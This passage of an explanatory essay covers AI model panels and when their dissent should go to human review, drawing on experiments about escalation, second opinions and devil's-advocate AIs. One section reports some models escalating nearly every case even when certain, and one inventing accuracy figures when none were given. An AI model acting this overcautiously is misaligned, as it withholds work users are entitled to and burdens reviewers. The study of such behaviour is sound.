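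The same rule applies to unanimous votes. In the trap example, 51 of the 743 unanimous answers were wrong, so a perfect reviewer should check those too if preventing an error is worth more than about 15 reviews. If it is worth fewer than ten, the reviewer should check nothing, so dissent affects the decision only between ten and 15. Without the traps, one unanimous answer in 730 was wrong, and dissent would determine what to check whenever preventing an error is worth between ten and 730 reviews.

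The rule also assumes that a review never does harm. Suppose the reviewer catches half the errors but overturns 5% of the correct answers. Checking all 257 splits would then fix 13 answers and spoil almost 12, so the work would be worthwhile only if preventing one error were worth about 180 reviews. If the reviewer overturned 6%, checking the splits would lower accuracy.

### Cheaper uses of dissent

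Logging the dissent takes the least effort of any alternative to a full review. It doesn't help with the current case, but the correct answer often becomes known later, when a biopsy settles a diagnosis or a borrower repays a loan. The operator can then work out how often split votes were wrong and how often each model's objections were right, and needs both numbers to set the review rule.

If the correct answers never become known on their own, the operator can review a random sample. A sample of 50 from the 257 splits would contain about five errors, so the estimate would be rough, and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

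When reviewers have time to check only some disagreements, a program can rank them by the chance of an error times the harm it would do, so that a weak objection about a possible cancer comes above a strong one about a spelling mistake.

The remaining option is to show the dissent beside the answer. Every user then becomes a reviewer, with whatever time and skill they have. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning visible when it concerns a serious risk, even if the system presents a single reconciled answer. The review rule supports this, since the risk of a very harmful error can justify a check even when the objection is probably wrong.

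### Why the models shouldn't decide when to escalate

An operator could instead let the models decide when to ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how consistently they do this. They use the same rule with a perfect reviewer, which means that a model should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold is 75%.

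Eight models, most of them now old, predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. For each case, the model received a simple statistical rule and its accuracy, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with a high credit score. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

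The table shows the stated accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, estimated by fitting a straight line to its choices. The last column shows how many times worse than a review an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
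| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither size nor maker predicted the threshold. The two GPT-5 models' thresholds differed by 38 percentage points, and the larger Qwen was more cautious than the smaller one. In a panel where any member could escalate a case, the most cautious model's threshold would in effect determine which cases the panel escalated.

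Telling the models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which made the lower-penalty choice 62% of the time before and 64% after. When it could also reason at length, it made that choice 79% of the time. With both changes, GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 87%.

Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of a review. After training, its choices were almost perfect, even for films, which it had not been trained on. But an ordinary program can do this calculation without training. When the prompt left out the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review.

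These results support using a fixed rule outside the models. The operator measures how often the group's answer is wrong for each kind of split, decides how bad each outcome would be, and has a program apply the same threshold to every case. Replacing one model with another then changes the measured error rates but not the rule.

### How people react to a second answer

Experiments with people usually measure over-reliance (following an AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Showing dissent tends to reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

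Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide whether each of 20 hotel reviews was real or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions. Some also saw an explanation that highlighted words supporting the prediction. Others saw this explanation followed by a second model's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words.

People who saw the dissenting explanation followed the first model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw only one explanation. They also followed them less often than people who saw a single model's evidence for both sides, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. But their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and they reported the least trust in the AI. Reingold and colleagues deliberately included many of the first model's errors, so it was wrong on eight of the 20 reviews. In ordinary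 use it was wrong about 13% of the time, so there would be fewer errors for extra suspicion to prevent.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured both effects in three larger experiments. In the first, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Most participants also saw another person's verdict on each review. This second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

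In the regression results, a typical participant with no second opinion had an 87% chance of following the AI when it was right and a 79% chance when it was wrong. If a peer who usually agreed with the AI disagreed this time, the chances fell to 67% and 55%. People reacted to the disagreement almost as strongly when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

At those rates, showing a conflicting opinion raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 45% of the conflicts. If people reacted to the 257 split votes the same way, they would fix about six wrong answers and spoil about 46 correct ones. The damage might be smaller with a real panel, because a user would see two models against one instead of one against one. Still, a layperson can be wrong to change an answer because of a split, even if the split is a good reason for an expert to check it.

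In the second experiment, with 516 people, it made no clear difference whether participants thought the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that received second opinions.

The third experiment, in which participants saw the second opinion only if they asked for it, had a more encouraging result. Just over a third ever asked. When the AI was wrong, those who asked for opinions from peers who usually agreed with it followed it 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. They did not reject the AI's correct advice significantly more often. However, this comparison includes only 31 people who chose to ask, and their gain in accuracy, from 69% to 73%, could be due to chance.

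People may cope better with a panel than with a single conflicting opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in Japan predict incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates. Each participant gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one on incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and on dating, but not clearly on reoffending. With five AIs, they were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task.

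Advice from the AIs still improved people's accuracy on all three tasks when one AI dissented, whether the split was 2:1 or 4:1. When five AIs split 3:2, accuracy did not rise significantly on any task. By the margin rule, a 2:1 vote and a 3:2 vote are equally strong evidence, so the difference may lie in how people handled the advice. With five AIs, they had to read five explanations one after another, and Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even splits confused them. No participant saw only the majority's answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the dissent would have led to better or worse decisions.

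### Well-aimed and badly aimed warnings

The value of a warning depends heavily on whether it appears in the right cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person described a piece, and an AI that could see all the pieces chose one and reported what it had done, but the person couldn't see the choice. 210 people read these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. The AI had chosen the wrong piece about 64% of the time.

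| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubts added only to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubts added when the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

In the third row, the researchers used the answer key to add doubts to about half of the wrong moves, which no real system could do. In the fourth row, they used the AI's own uncertainty, and 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong. About 64% of randomly flagged moves would have been wrong, so these warnings carried almost no information. When a doubt appeared on a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, although this group had only 13 moves.

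A dissent that hardly predicts error would probably work like the doubts in the fourth row. The operator should therefore check whether a panel's splits predict error before showing them to anyone. The description was safer to add because it lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without affecting acceptance of correct ones. It gave people something to compare with their own instructions, much as a minority report can point to a particular shadow on a scan.

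Explaining a warning more fully may add little. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain. But their confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 whether or not the uncertainty was explained. The explanation also made no difference to how much they said they relied on the AI.

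### AI objectors in group discussions

Overseers often work in groups, where a program can object during the discussion. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 groups of two or three people who had to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Each group received a recommendation from an AI. In most groups, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, also played devil's advocate. It challenged either the recommendation or the group's initial majority. In some groups it asked a few questions at the start, and in others it replied throughout.

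Only the version that challenged the recommendation throughout the discussion raised accuracy. The gain was small and barely statistically significant, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested four versions on several outcomes. The version that challenged the majority, which is closest to ordinary dissent, had no significant effect. No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations.

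The most accurate groups had the longest discussions but rated their own performance lowest. Compared with groups that had no devil's advocate, they also found their teammates' information less useful. An operator who judged dissent by user satisfaction might have removed the only version of it that helped.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit with GPT-5 as a facilitator. In the study, 138 three-person groups had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. After each message, the facilitator rated how much it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative because the group was agreeing too quickly. It spoke only if one of these options scored above 70 out of 100. It was not told which candidate was best.

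Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote to each member privately. The experiment can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries and prompts. When the facilitator addressed the whole group, members revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the private version worked equally well without a clear rise in the number of these facts revealed.

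The objector's effects on the people in the group can matter too. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted it was worth the mental effort if the decision stayed the same.

An AI doesn't have to take a side. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate. Each had strengths, but the analyst may be the better choice when the AI is not very accurate. This suggests that when models split almost evenly, the system could set out the evidence for each answer without recommending either.

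### The case against showing dissent

Much dissent is noise. Sasahara and colleagues show that if independent models are each less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel will split, with two or more members on each side, at least as often as its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this takes at least 14 members. An overseer who investigated every such split would spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

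The vote count solves much of this problem. In that panel of 14, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A program can send the narrow splits for review and log the rest. Because real models share errors, the cut-off should come from past results, not from the formula.

Too many warnings can also make reviewers careless. Clinicians who see constant drug-safety warnings start to dismiss them without reading, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the review rule, the chance of catching an error then falls as the number of reviews rises. Suppose a reviewer who checks all 257 splits catches 40% of the 26 errors, or about ten. If a ranking puts 16 of those errors among the top 100 cases, a reviewer who checks only those cases and catches 80% of their errors would find about 13. It is still unclear whether dissent from AI panels causes this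 fatigue, because participants in the experiments on individual users judged at most 50 cases in one session, not hundreds a week.

Another worry is false balance, or presenting a weak position as if it were as credible as a strong one. Lu and colleagues' results suggest the worry is justified. One set of peers agreed with the AI on only 30% of the film reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, those peers were right on at most 55%, little better than guessing. Yet when one of them disagreed with a correct recommendation, the typical participant's chance of following the AI fell from 87% to 73%.

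Participants saw these peers' verdicts without any record of their accuracy. A minority report that gives the vote count and the dissenter's past accuracy should make it harder to mistake a 2:1 vote for an even split, but none of these experiments tested whether people would use that information well.

A wrong objection can also be persuasive. In the hotel-review experiment, a few people said they followed whichever model had highlighted more words, which is no guide to the truth. A fluent minority report could mislead people in the same way. The best protection is to give the report to someone who can check its claims. In the puzzle experiment, people made better judgements when they could compare the AI's choice with the instructions or see the board. If a user can't check anything, it may be better to tell them the case is under review than to ask them to choose between two arguments.

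Finally, showing dissent can shift the blame to the overseer. If a system displays every objection, its operator can say after a mistake that the overseer saw the warning and ignored it. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI was responsible for the outcome of their decisions. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings ranged from 1.0 to 1.7, with no significant difference between one, three and five AIs. One participant wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". Because people in this position already accept most of the responsibility, an operator can easily leave it with them.

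If the dissent were hidden, the overseer would still approve the answer but know less about it, so hiding it would not make this fairer. A better safeguard is to record in a log what the overseer saw, how long they had, and who set the threshold for review. If an operator sends 257 split decisions to someone with time to check 50, anyone reading the log can see that the operator chose to leave the other 207 unchecked.
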